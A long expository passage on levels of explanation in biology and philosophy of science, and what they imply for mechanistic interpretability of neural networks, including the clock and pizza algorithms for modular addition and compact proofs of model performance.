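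Molecular detail can even correct a higher-level explanation, which Baetu calls "explanatory interference" in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*. Classical geneticists could tell whether two mutants had faults in the same gene by crossing them. If the offspring were normal, each parent had supplied what the other lacked, so the faults lay in different genes. Baetu imagines a chemical pathway that needs three enzymes, each with its own gene. One of the genes never varies in the population under study. The products of the other two work only when joined together, so crosses between their mutants fail to produce normal offspring. A geneticist relying on crosses alone would therefore count one gene instead of three.

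In Baetu's view, the explanation keeps its classical form and the molecular data change which genes go into it, so the example doesn't show that molecular biology replaces classical genetics. But it matters to anyone who prefers the higher level, because simplicity doesn't make an explanation with the wrong number of genes better than a complicated one that is correct.

### Whether the preference is only ours

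In the 1980s, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg agreed that the chemical pathways from genes to red eyes in fruit flies are too intricate for a molecular account to be useful in practice. Unlike Kitcher, he attributed this to human limits and thought that molecular explanations would be the best ones in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later became more hopeful about using them in practice, largely because advances in storing and processing information might let biologists handle far more of the detail.

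Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, supports his view with the example of the fruit-fly embryo. Before fertilisation, cells next to the egg make RNA from the *bicoid* gene, and this RNA collects at the end of the egg that will become the front of the animal. After fertilisation, the egg uses the RNA to make a protein, which becomes less concentrated as it spreads towards the other end. High concentrations of the protein switch one gene on, low concentrations switch it off, and the protein's absence switches on another gene. The products of such genes control further genes, and the embryo divides into segments step by step.

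Embryologists had long described the stages of embryonic development, but they could say little about why one stage followed another. Rosenberg concludes that in this field the higher-level generalisations describe what needs explaining, and the explanation is molecular. When a higher-level explanation seems best, he argues, it is best only "for us", because the molecular one is too complex for people to uncover, state or use in time.

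The embryo is strong evidence against the view that higher-level explanations are always better. It is weaker evidence that the lowest level is best, because a concentration is itself a higher-level quantity. Many arrangements of protein molecules give the same concentration, and the explanation doesn't include the position of any one molecule. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, whose work inspired Rosenberg's discussion, asked whether one could compute an embryo from its DNA, RNA and proteins. He thought it might be feasible if biologists found a way to describe development without following the detailed behaviour of every cell.

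Rosenberg is right that a being with unlimited memory could do without many of our concepts. It could predict which genes a pea would inherit without thinking about pairs. But if it asked why peas and flies show the same proportions, and noticed that the forces that move the chromosomes don't affect those proportions, it would have arrived at Kitcher's explanation. That explanation would still be true, even though a more intelligent being would have less need of it for prediction.

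Sober thinks neither side can win, because there is no objective rule for choosing between breadth and depth. Suppose one peg and board are wooden and another pair is steel. The explanation by shape treats the two pairs alike, and the atomic explanation shows how they differ. Sober regards the choice between these explanations as a matter of taste. Someone who wants to know what the pairs have in common will choose the explanation by shape, while others may find it more illuminating to learn that different materials lead to the same result.

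He doesn't regard everything about explanation as a matter of taste. Someone who said that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green would be wrong, since changing the colour would make no difference. But this test cannot show that the shape causes the outcome and the atoms don't. Changing the atoms while keeping the shape would not alter the outcome either, but nobody can run the reverse test by keeping every atom where it is and changing the shape.

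Sober also suspects that many people appeal to multiple realisability because they fear that a complete physics would make psychology and biology superfluous, so they look for something physics could never explain. He replies that scientists accept a higher-level claim because the evidence supports it, and they don't have to discard it when they find a lower-level explanation of the same event. For example, "She has lung cancer because she smoked" remains true after chemists identify what in the smoke caused it.

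Smoking is also Sober's best counterexample to Putnam. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients, that the first gives a smoker a 20 per cent chance of cancer and the second a 10 per cent chance, and that 70 per cent of smokers inhale the first. Smokers as a group then have a risk of

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%

If manufacturers changed their recipes so that only 30 per cent of smokers inhaled the first ingredient, the figure would fall to 13 per cent, though the chemistry would not change. A smoker deciding which brand to give up first should not rely on the higher-level figure alone. Putnam's argument gives no way to tell cases like this, where the details matter, from the case of the peg.

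### Detail that makes no difference

In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with just the detail that makes a difference to the effect. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Saying that she pecked because the target had a colour would be too broad, since she ignores blue targets, so "red" meets the requirement.

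Yablo went further and called the claim about scarlet false. Shapiro and Sober objected with a numerical example. Suppose a quantity *Y* takes the value 6 when *X* is 3 and also when *X* is 22. If *X* is 3, it would be odd to deny that this caused *Y* to be 6 merely because 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, agrees with them and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as "any colour makes her peck" does. The claim about scarlet has only the lesser fault of omitting a dependence that does exist, because it leaves out the other shades of red.

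*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) adds the idea of conditional irrelevance, which makes the choice of level testable. Lower-level details are irrelevant, given a higher-level variable, if the effect never changes when they are varied in every way that leaves that variable fixed. With Sophie, the test is to show her every shade of red and see whether she pecks at each one. In the smoking example, it is to check whether the two ingredients carry the same risk. They don't, so "smokes" is too coarse for predicting cancer.

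The lower-level details can still matter in some ways. *Autonomy generalised* stresses that they matter as long as the higher-level variable has not been fixed, because changing the atoms enough would change the peg's shape. Independence can also be partial, with some details mattering and others not. A foam-rubber cube the size of Putnam's peg could be squashed through either hole, so size and shape alone are not enough. Adding rigidity to the description solves this problem without describing each atom.

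Whether the condition holds depends on the system and also on the effect in question:

| What is fixed | An effect for which this is enough | An effect that depends on further detail |
|---|---|---|
| The peg's size, shape and rigidity | Which hole it goes through | Whether it floats |
| The target is red | Whether Sophie pecks | How fast she pecks, if brighter shades excite her more |
| Chromosome pairs separate independently | The proportions of gene combinations | Whether a given poison stops the separation |
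| Which version of a gene is dominant | How many offspring show the trait | Which treatment would help |

The plant poison colchicine shows why the chemistry matters in the third row. It binds to the protein that forms the spindle's threads, which keeps chromosomes from separating. Nobody could have worked that out from the arithmetic of pairs. Kitcher can therefore be right about the proportions, and Waters about everything else geneticists want to know.

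This makes the choice of level less a matter of taste than Sober suggests. People may choose freely what they want explained, but once they have chosen, experiments determine which details they can leave out. The reply to Kim's argument against higher-level causes relied on the same kind of test. Woodward reports that the psychologists Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng found that something like proportionality strongly influences people's causal judgements, though he knows of little other research on this. Whether Sophie pecks at crimson does not depend on whether people care about proportionality.

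None of this shows that a complete lower-level account would leave something out, as the argument from emergence requires. The statement about scarlet is incomplete because it mentions only one shade. A table of Sophie's response to every shade would omit nothing, and anyone could see from it that she pecks at all the reds, though it would be longer than necessary. Similarly, we can't learn from the activations in a single run which changes would have prevented a refusal, but the weights determine what would happen under each change. A lower-level account that covers what would happen in other cases, as well as what did happen, contains the higher-level pattern, although finding the pattern may take a lot of work. Causal emergence likewise gave a reason to drop detail but didn't show that the lower-level account was missing anything.

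Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the account gives poor guidance because it recommends explanations that are either at too low a level or at so high a level that they are almost empty. For example, "Sophie pecked because something happened that makes her peck" passes the test, since no further detail could make a difference to whether she pecks, but it explains nothing. The test is useful only for variables that people can identify without looking at the effect, as they can identify red without checking whether a pigeon pecks at it. Explaining a model's refusal by citing a feature that researchers defined as "whatever makes the model refuse" would be just as empty.

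### Mechanisms that span levels

Carl Craver, William Bechtel and other philosophers of science, often called the new mechanists, doubt that we have to choose between levels. They start from how biologists explain things, which is usually by looking for a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a definition that many of them share, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for a phenomenon. The lac operon fits this definition well, and the phenomenon in its case is the switching of its genes.

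On this view, something is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is a working part of that mechanism. The repressor's binding to the DNA is at a lower level than the switching of the operon because it contributes to the switching. Levels are therefore defined only within a mechanism, not as layers running through all of nature from physics at the bottom to society at the top. It makes no sense to ask whether the repressor's binding is at a higher or lower level than the firing of a nerve cell, which belongs to an unrelated mechanism.

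Size is also a poor guide, since parts of very different sizes can belong to the same level. Explaining something may even require looking at larger things rather than smaller ones. To explain how genes assort, biologists turned to chromosomes, the much larger structures that contain them.

One of several criticisms of this notion of levels is that it only says which parts belong to which wholes. The criticism has some merit, but the mechanists' main point requires only parts and wholes. A mechanistic explanation connects what the whole does with what its parts do, so it is neither purely higher-level nor purely lower-level.

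Bechtel describes the search for mechanisms as looking "down, around and up". For the lac operon, researchers look down to find the pocket in the repressor that allolactose fits into. They look around to see how the repressor, the operator and the polymerase are arranged so that the repressor can block the polymerase. They look up to see that the bacterium lives in a gut where lactose comes and goes. In Turkheimer's example of a society that abuses red-haired children, researchers who only look down find the genes for red hair and miss the prejudice.

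According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists require only that an explanation of how something works reveal some of the relevant structure inside it. They don't believe that more detail always makes an explanation better. A rule that only relates inputs to outputs may predict well and may identify a genuine cause, but it doesn't explain how the system works. The mechanists' requirement leaves open how much detail to include, and Woodward's condition is useful for deciding that.

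Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply these ideas to neural networks. They argue that anyone looking for a mechanism needs to study both a network's inner workings and its behaviour, although researchers often treat the study of behaviour as a poor substitute. Behaviour shows what there is to explain, and the pattern of a network's errors can suggest which procedure it follows. For example, a network that adds numbers digit by digit, as Marr's cash register does, might make more mistakes when a sum requires a lot of carrying. Researchers who found this pattern would know what to look for inside the network.

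Williams and colleagues also use terms from the philosophy of mind to distinguish two sides of a feature. Its vehicle is the pattern of activity inside the network, and its content is what that pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers disagree about what gives a pattern its content, which may depend on the inputs that trigger the pattern or on what the network does with it. Someone who calls a feature "danger" therefore goes beyond listing activations and makes a claim about how they relate to the world.

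Williams and colleagues also suggest that a network may have no single correct division into parts, just as a biologist may study an organ, its cells or the molecules in them. A common method for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers choose how long the list is, and a longer one tends to split features into finer ones. Many researchers treat this splitting as a defect because they assume that one list is correct. Williams and colleagues instead recommend judging a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

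They use the same reasoning to answer Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Since mechanisms occur at many levels, researchers who look for them need not regard the smallest parts as the most important or the most real. This answers the general charge of reductionism well, but it doesn't show that any particular study has picked a useful level.

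The choice among divisions depends on how the model behaves as well as on one's goals. Suppose a short list of features contains one for dangerous requests, and a longer list splits it into one for poisons and one for explosives. If the model refuses in the same way whichever of the two is active, the single feature is enough to explain the refusals. If it refuses questions about explosives but answers those about poisons with the number of a poison helpline, explaining its replies requires the finer division.

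## What carries over from organisms to neural networks

People who extend the argument from emergence to neural networks treat the weights as the network's lowest level, like the molecules in a plant. Findings about plants apply to networks only as far as this comparison holds. The weights could correspond to an organism's physics, its genome or its grown body, and it matters which one people have in mind.

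### Physics, genome or grown body

The comparison between a network's weights and physics is the loosest, partly because the weights are not the lowest level. Chips and electrons lie below them, though nobody thinks an explanation of a refusal needs those. The laws of physics are also the same for every plant, whereas two networks of identical design can have quite different weights. Such networks do share the rule for calculating a neuron's activation. If that rule is like a law of physics, the weights are more like one particular arrangement of atoms.

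The weights look more like a genome if we treat the prompt, the text a user gives the model, as the environment and the reply as the trait. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make a similar comparison from the biological side in *The Genomic Code*, arguing that a genome works like a generative model, a network that produces new examples of a type, such as pictures of horses. In their account, genes are the network's nodes, and its weights are how strongly regulatory molecules bind to DNA and RNA. Evolution sets these weights, as training does in a neural network, and the developing embryo unpacks the compressed result. One genome can also produce several forms. Temperature determines the sex of some reptiles, and in many ant species the same genome can produce a worker or a queen. Similarly, one set of weights can produce a refusal for one prompt and a cake recipe for another.

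In neural networks, as in organisms, many-to-many connections at a lower level can coexist with fairly separate parts at a higher one. Most genetic variants affect many traits slightly, and most traits depend on many variants, yet breeders can raise one trait without shifting the averages of all the others. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to image generators that let a user change a face's age or add glasses separately, because combinations of internal numbers control these features independently.

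The comparison also has limits, some of which Mitchell and Cheney point out. A network usually starts from random weights and learns from data, while an animal inherits the results of evolution. As an embryo grows, it builds the machinery that reads its genome, and this machinery changes which parts of the genome are active. A language model's weights, by contrast, stay the same while it writes. Nor does DNA always correspond to weights, because Mitchell and Cheney also match the letters of DNA to the short list of numbers that a generative model expands into a picture, which are activations.

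The weights can also correspond to the grown body. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares studying a finished model to anatomy and studying its training to embryology. In this analogy, the code that sets up and trains the network corresponds to the genome, and the training data corresponds to the environment. A prompt is more like a stimulus to an adult, such as a tap on the knee.

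In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to a model with three million weights and sixteen attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. For many short pieces of text, they estimated how disturbing each head's weights would affect the prediction of the next token. This gave sixteen numbers per piece, which they treated as a biologist treats the activity of genes in a cell. They mapped the pieces at four points in training, placing those with similar numbers close together. Early on, different kinds of token were mixed up. By the end, the starts of words, the ends of words and numerals had separated into bands, and spaces and line breaks formed a "fin" that nobody had noticed in earlier studies of the model. Three more models with different random starting weights developed similarly.

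The map shows texts, so its "body plan" is not a plan of the network's parts. It is long and thin mostly because one direction accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. The similarity across four runs is more interesting. Summers and Dinneen found that tiny changes to the starting weights can lead to a different network, but some of what training produces evidently doesn't depend on those changes.

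If a network's weights are like a genome, they don't explain a decision without the prompt. The weights can also be compared to a grown body. Explaining a decision from the weights and the prompt is then like explaining a knee jerk from the nerves and the tap, which physiologists can do without knowing about the patient's genes or childhood.

### An interaction between one weight and one input

The genome comparison gives interaction its best chance of being an obstacle, because it treats the effect of a weight as something that varies with the prompt. The effect does vary, even in a network with a single neuron. Suppose its output is

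*y* = max(0, *wx* − 1)

where *w* is its only weight and *x* its only input. Like the neuron with two inputs, it turns negative totals into zero. If *x* is 1, raising *w* from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the total only rises from −1 to 0. If *x* is 3, the same change adds 2 to the output. Asking how much the weight contributes in general makes no more sense than asking how many inches of a woman's height come from her genes.

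Each column of the following table is a norm of reaction for one weight:

| Input *x* | Output if *w* = 0 | Output if *w* = 1 | Output if *w* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last two columns cross, as the yields of the two crop genotypes did, so no change of scale could remove this interaction. Yet the formula accounts for all nine entries and every other combination of weight and input.

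Biologists had to discover the mechanism behind the interaction in the lac operon, whereas the mechanism of the artificial neuron is already given by its formula. Interaction itself is therefore not an obstacle, though a large network contains billions of such interactions and their number may be one.

### Complete access

Geneticists can't raise copies of one person in different surroundings, but a researcher who has a network's weights can run the same network on a thousand prompts, change one weight, and run it on the same prompts again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this level of access and control as impossible in biological systems.

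Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms. They give three reasons to expect biologists' methods to work better on networks than on the brain, which biologists still don't understand. First, researchers know a network's design, its training data and every one of its weights, at least if they work for the company that built it. Second, they can perform any intervention and trace all its consequences inside the network. Third, they can build networks that are easier to study, for example by using simpler functions where this doesn't hurt performance much, which nobody can do with brains.

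Nobody had all the relevant facts about the yarrow plants, but researchers can get all the facts about a single run of a neural network. They can record every activation, and they can repeat the run exactly if they keep the same chips, software and random numbers. If the network's decisions are still hard to explain, the reason can't be missing information about what happened inside it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say much the same about training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they describe the obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

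### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether neuroscientists would understand the brain if they had this much data about it. They tested the idea on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so a computer could simulate all of them. Jonas and Kording ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as a kind of behaviour.

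They first imitated studies of brain damage by jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether the console could still draw the first picture of each game. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out small general steps, such as part of an addition, and the processor is the same in every game. The games differ in the program it reads from the cartridge. A transistor that matters only to *Donkey Kong* is presumably needed for a step that the other two games don't use while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

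Other methods gave equally misleading or thin results:

- Some transistors switched more or less often depending on how bright the latest dot on the screen was, as cells in the visual system respond to light. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show has any direct connection with brightness.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
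- A statistical test of which areas influence one another found some real connections but also missed an obvious one.
- Boiling all the activity down to six patterns turned up the processor's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both really exist, but finding them did not reveal how the processor works.

An engineering student can explain the processor much better than the standard methods did. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation covers the whole machine down to its smallest parts, and it was available all along. The standard methods' failure to find it therefore doesn't show that the processor has powers beyond its transistors. Researchers who fail to explain a neural network may likewise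 have the wrong methods, or may not yet have found the right description.

The chip differs from a trained network in an important way because a small team designed it in tidy, named modules, while nothing about training requires such a neat structure. Jonas and Kording also made the chip harder to study than necessary by recording only the opening seconds of three complicated programs. They note that damaging transistors would be much more informative if one could control which code was running. Interpretability researchers usually have this kind of control, since they can write prompts that differ in a single word.

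### Borrowing the methods of biologists

Kästner and Crook agree that isolated measurements are not enough and recommend three activities that biologists use together. Decomposition breaks what a system does into simpler tasks. Localisation assigns each task to a part of the system, which may be spread over many neurons. Recomposition puts the parts back together to check whether they do what the system does.

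Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill*, of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team first sorted the neurons of the early layers into families by what they responded to, such as lines or contrasts of colour. One family seemed to detect curves. The team followed the weights back towards the input and found that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. The neurons might have been responding to curved objects that were common in the training pictures, so the team tested them on artificial curves and found that filling or recolouring the shapes made no difference. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the original detects curves, and it responded to images much as the original did.

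The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, and Olah's team could describe what they do in a few sentences. Their description explains the circuit from its weights, and rebuilding the circuit is a stronger test than any that Jonas and Kording's methods offered. The explanation covers only a small part of an image network, though, so it doesn't show that every other part is as orderly.

Removing a part can also mislead researchers in a way that better access doesn't prevent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden loss disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region normally does. In language models, later components sometimes compensate for an attention head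 that researchers have switched off, to a degree that varies with the input. The paper concludes that showing a part matters is only a first step, and that researchers should also say which operation they think the part performs, then predict which internal quantities will change when they disturb it and which won't.

### Why these weights?

"Why is this plant tall?" can be a question about how the plant grew or about how it works now. In organisms the two are hard to separate, because genes that help build the body go on regulating it afterwards. In a neural network, why training produced these weights and why the network, given its weights, produced a particular output can be asked separately. Most of the evidence on gene–environment interaction in traits concerns how organisms came to be as they are, so it is more relevant to the question about training, while the argument from emergence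 draws its conclusion about how the network produces an output in a single run.

Some researchers have proposed concentrating on the second. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand this code. Nobody they knew felt the same about the millions of weights that training produces. They therefore suggested explaining a network by three things:

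- the objective, a measure of error that training tries to reduce;
- the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect;
- the learning rule, which says how each error changes the weights.

They recommended that neuroscientists take the same approach and ask how the brain learns before asking how it works. In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) made a similar suggestion about whole organisms. They observed that engineers took very little interest in particular weights and focused on the process that generates them. Biologists who can't work out how thousands of components produce a trait might still learn from the way evolution works how genetic changes tend to affect that trait.

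This kind of explanation is useful for engineers, who can change the recipe to get a new network. But it leaves out the training data, which supplies most of the information in the weights. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can communicate the data compactly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists will always have to include a whole set of training images in their account of vision.

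A chatbot's objective, architecture and learning rule can't by themselves explain why it refuses a request, because they leave out the training examples. Suppose a company trains two chatbots that share all three, but only one learns from examples of refusing dangerous requests. That chatbot declines a dangerous request, and the other answers it. Adding that its makers trained it on refusals explains the difference well enough for many purposes. But if the chatbot also refused a harmless question about killing weeds, this wouldn't explain why. Someone would have to examine how the network processes the question, or which training examples made it so cautious. Barez and colleagues survey methods for the latter, which estimate how a network's output would have changed if it had learned from somewhat different examples.

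Explaining networks by their training has made progress since 2019. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. Its best results concern broad quantities. For example, error falls along smooth curves as networks grow, and engineers can find a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. Researchers can also solve the mathematics of training completely for some very simple networks. The prediction of when small language models acquire induction is the same kind of work.

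The theory is still far from explaining large language models, and Simon and colleagues expect that getting there will be "a heavy lift". Their open problems include how to describe the structure of natural data, how to define a feature mathematically, and how to predict the steepness of the error curves before training any networks. They also accept that the theory is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, the search for features and circuits to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology, and they think all three will probably be necessary. Physics here means the laws of training, so even people who take the comparison seriously don't equate physics with the finished weights.

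### Agents and their surroundings

The earlier points about complete access apply to a model that receives a prompt and answers it. Many models now work as agents that run programs, search the web or send messages, read what comes back and decide what to do next, sometimes for days. Each step is still calculated from weights and input, so if the operator logs every token the agent reads, someone could later derive each decision from the weights and the log.

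But the log doesn't contain the world that produced those tokens. Suppose an agent emails a supplier, gets an angry reply and cancels the order. Its operator can rerun the cancellation exactly and test whether a politer reply would have changed it. But the operator can't rerun the exchange to see what would have happened if the agent had worded its first email differently, because that depends on the supplier, whose mood and reasons aren't in any file. Kästner and Crook concede that studying a system's insides won't precisely predict all the effects of using it in a particular real-world setting. The missing facts are outside the network, just as the prejudice in Turkheimer's example was outside the red-haired child.

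## Small networks explained from their weights, and the problem of length

Olah's team explained one circuit in a large image network, but for some very small networks, researchers have explained almost the whole computation from the weights. These networks are counterexamples to the claim that nobody can explain any network's decisions from its weights. They are also small enough for researchers to measure how long an explanation has to be, and length is a serious problem for explanations of larger models.

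### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The network is built like a language model but is much smaller, with one attention layer, one layer of 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and the network learned to get the others right too.

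Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure it had learned. A 12-hour clock is enough to show the steps for 8 + 6:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. With 30 degrees to the hour, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. It combines the two points so that their angles add up, using the school formulas cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, where 2 is.
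3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the result. The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score.
4. It does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. At frequency 5, for example, each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°.

The last step makes the answer stand out:

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
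|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, but with both frequencies it scores at least 1 higher than every other answer. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies.

The pattern is visible in the weights. The weights that turn numbers into activations could have used 56 frequencies, but only six of these have noticeable strength, and the rest of the network uses five of the six. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent left over. Of the 512 neurons, 433 largely follow a single frequency.

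Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by intervening. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, whereas keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas gave, the error rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

Their account also explained why the network suddenly got good at new sums long after it had memorised the training ones, a pattern researchers call grokking. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular procedure had been growing since about the 1,400th pass, alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. The change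 inside the network was gradual, but they could not have predicted when accuracy would jump.

### One task, several procedures

The finished explanation is about circles, angles and frequencies, not individual weights. In Marr's scheme it belongs to the middle level, the level of procedures. But Nanda and colleagues found it by examining the weights and activations, and anyone can check it there. The case therefore counts against the idea that lower-level and higher-level explanations are alternatives.

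*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks built much like Nanda's often do the same task by another procedure, called the pizza procedure. Such a network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points and then doubles its angle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from one procedure to the other. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza procedure side by side.

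The difference shows up in sums such as 8 + 2, where the midpoint between the two numbers is the centre of the clock. The centre has no angle, so the pizza procedure gets no answer at that frequency. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that a pizza network compensates with extra frequencies twice as high as its main ones. Numbers opposite each other at one frequency land on the same point at double that frequency, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible.

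Nanda and colleagues had shown what the layer of neurons receives and outputs, but not how such simple neurons could double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the pizza network acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The rectangles' total area is close to the cosine of the doubled angle. The same account held for another 150 networks.

The variety may be smaller at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks differ in detail but share one algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same school formulas in an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

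How simple a network looks can depend on how its inputs are described. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers looked for frequencies in these networks, they found all of them, which suggested a messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. They had used 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition, but for multiplication it is better to arrange the numbers as powers of one number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add their positions to get 9, then count nine places around the list of six, ending at the third power, which is 6. This is correct because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the weights again show only a few frequencies, and the network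 turns out to multiply by adding positions on a circle.

The weights were the same in both analyses, but anyone who had seen only the earlier one could have concluded that the network had no short explanation.

### Terabytes and paragraphs

Each of these tasks can be stated in one line, but a chatbot's behaviour takes far longer to describe, and this is the basis of one objection to explaining chatbots from the inside. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which criticises the field as reductionist, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same job. They add that a short explanation would leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers,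 and that these are often the dangerous ones. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

The basic point about length is correct. A one-kilobyte paragraph contains about 8,000 binary digits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different paragraphs of that length. A terabyte contains about eight trillion, so almost no file of that size can be rebuilt from a one-paragraph summary. But many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so a description of the behaviour can be much shorter than the weights. A one-line program can replace the 200,000 weights of the addition network, for example, although nobody has found a short program that does what a chatbot does.

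This obstacle is size, which is unrelated to emergence. Nobody can fit a telephone directory into a paragraph without losing most of the numbers, even though its entries don't interact and nothing emerges from them. By contrast, the rules of the Game of Life fit into two sentences, but some of its patterns are very hard to predict.

Size is also less of an obstacle to explaining one decision than to explaining a whole model. A network that can name the capital of every American state has to store fifty facts, so a full account of what it stores has to include all fifty. Explaining why it answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas takes a few lines. The argument from emergence is about explaining decisions, and a model's size doesn't show that any particular decision needs a long explanation.

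The point about rare cases is harder to answer. People who worry about safety want to know what a model will do with requests nobody has tried, and they can't learn that from short explanations of past refusals. The pizza network has the same problem on a small scale. "It takes the midpoint and doubles the angle" is a good summary, but it leaves out what happens when the two numbers are nearly opposite. One more sentence about the extra frequencies fixes that. For a chatbot, nobody knows how many sentences the explanation would need, or how to tell when it is complete.

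### Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation of a network by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that proof guarantees. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the network but makes the proof very long. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a similar result with fewer calculations.

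Researchers trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are nearly 17 million possible sequences of four, and the networks got 99.92 per cent of them right on average. The explanation is simple. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 20 gets about 40 times as much as 17. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

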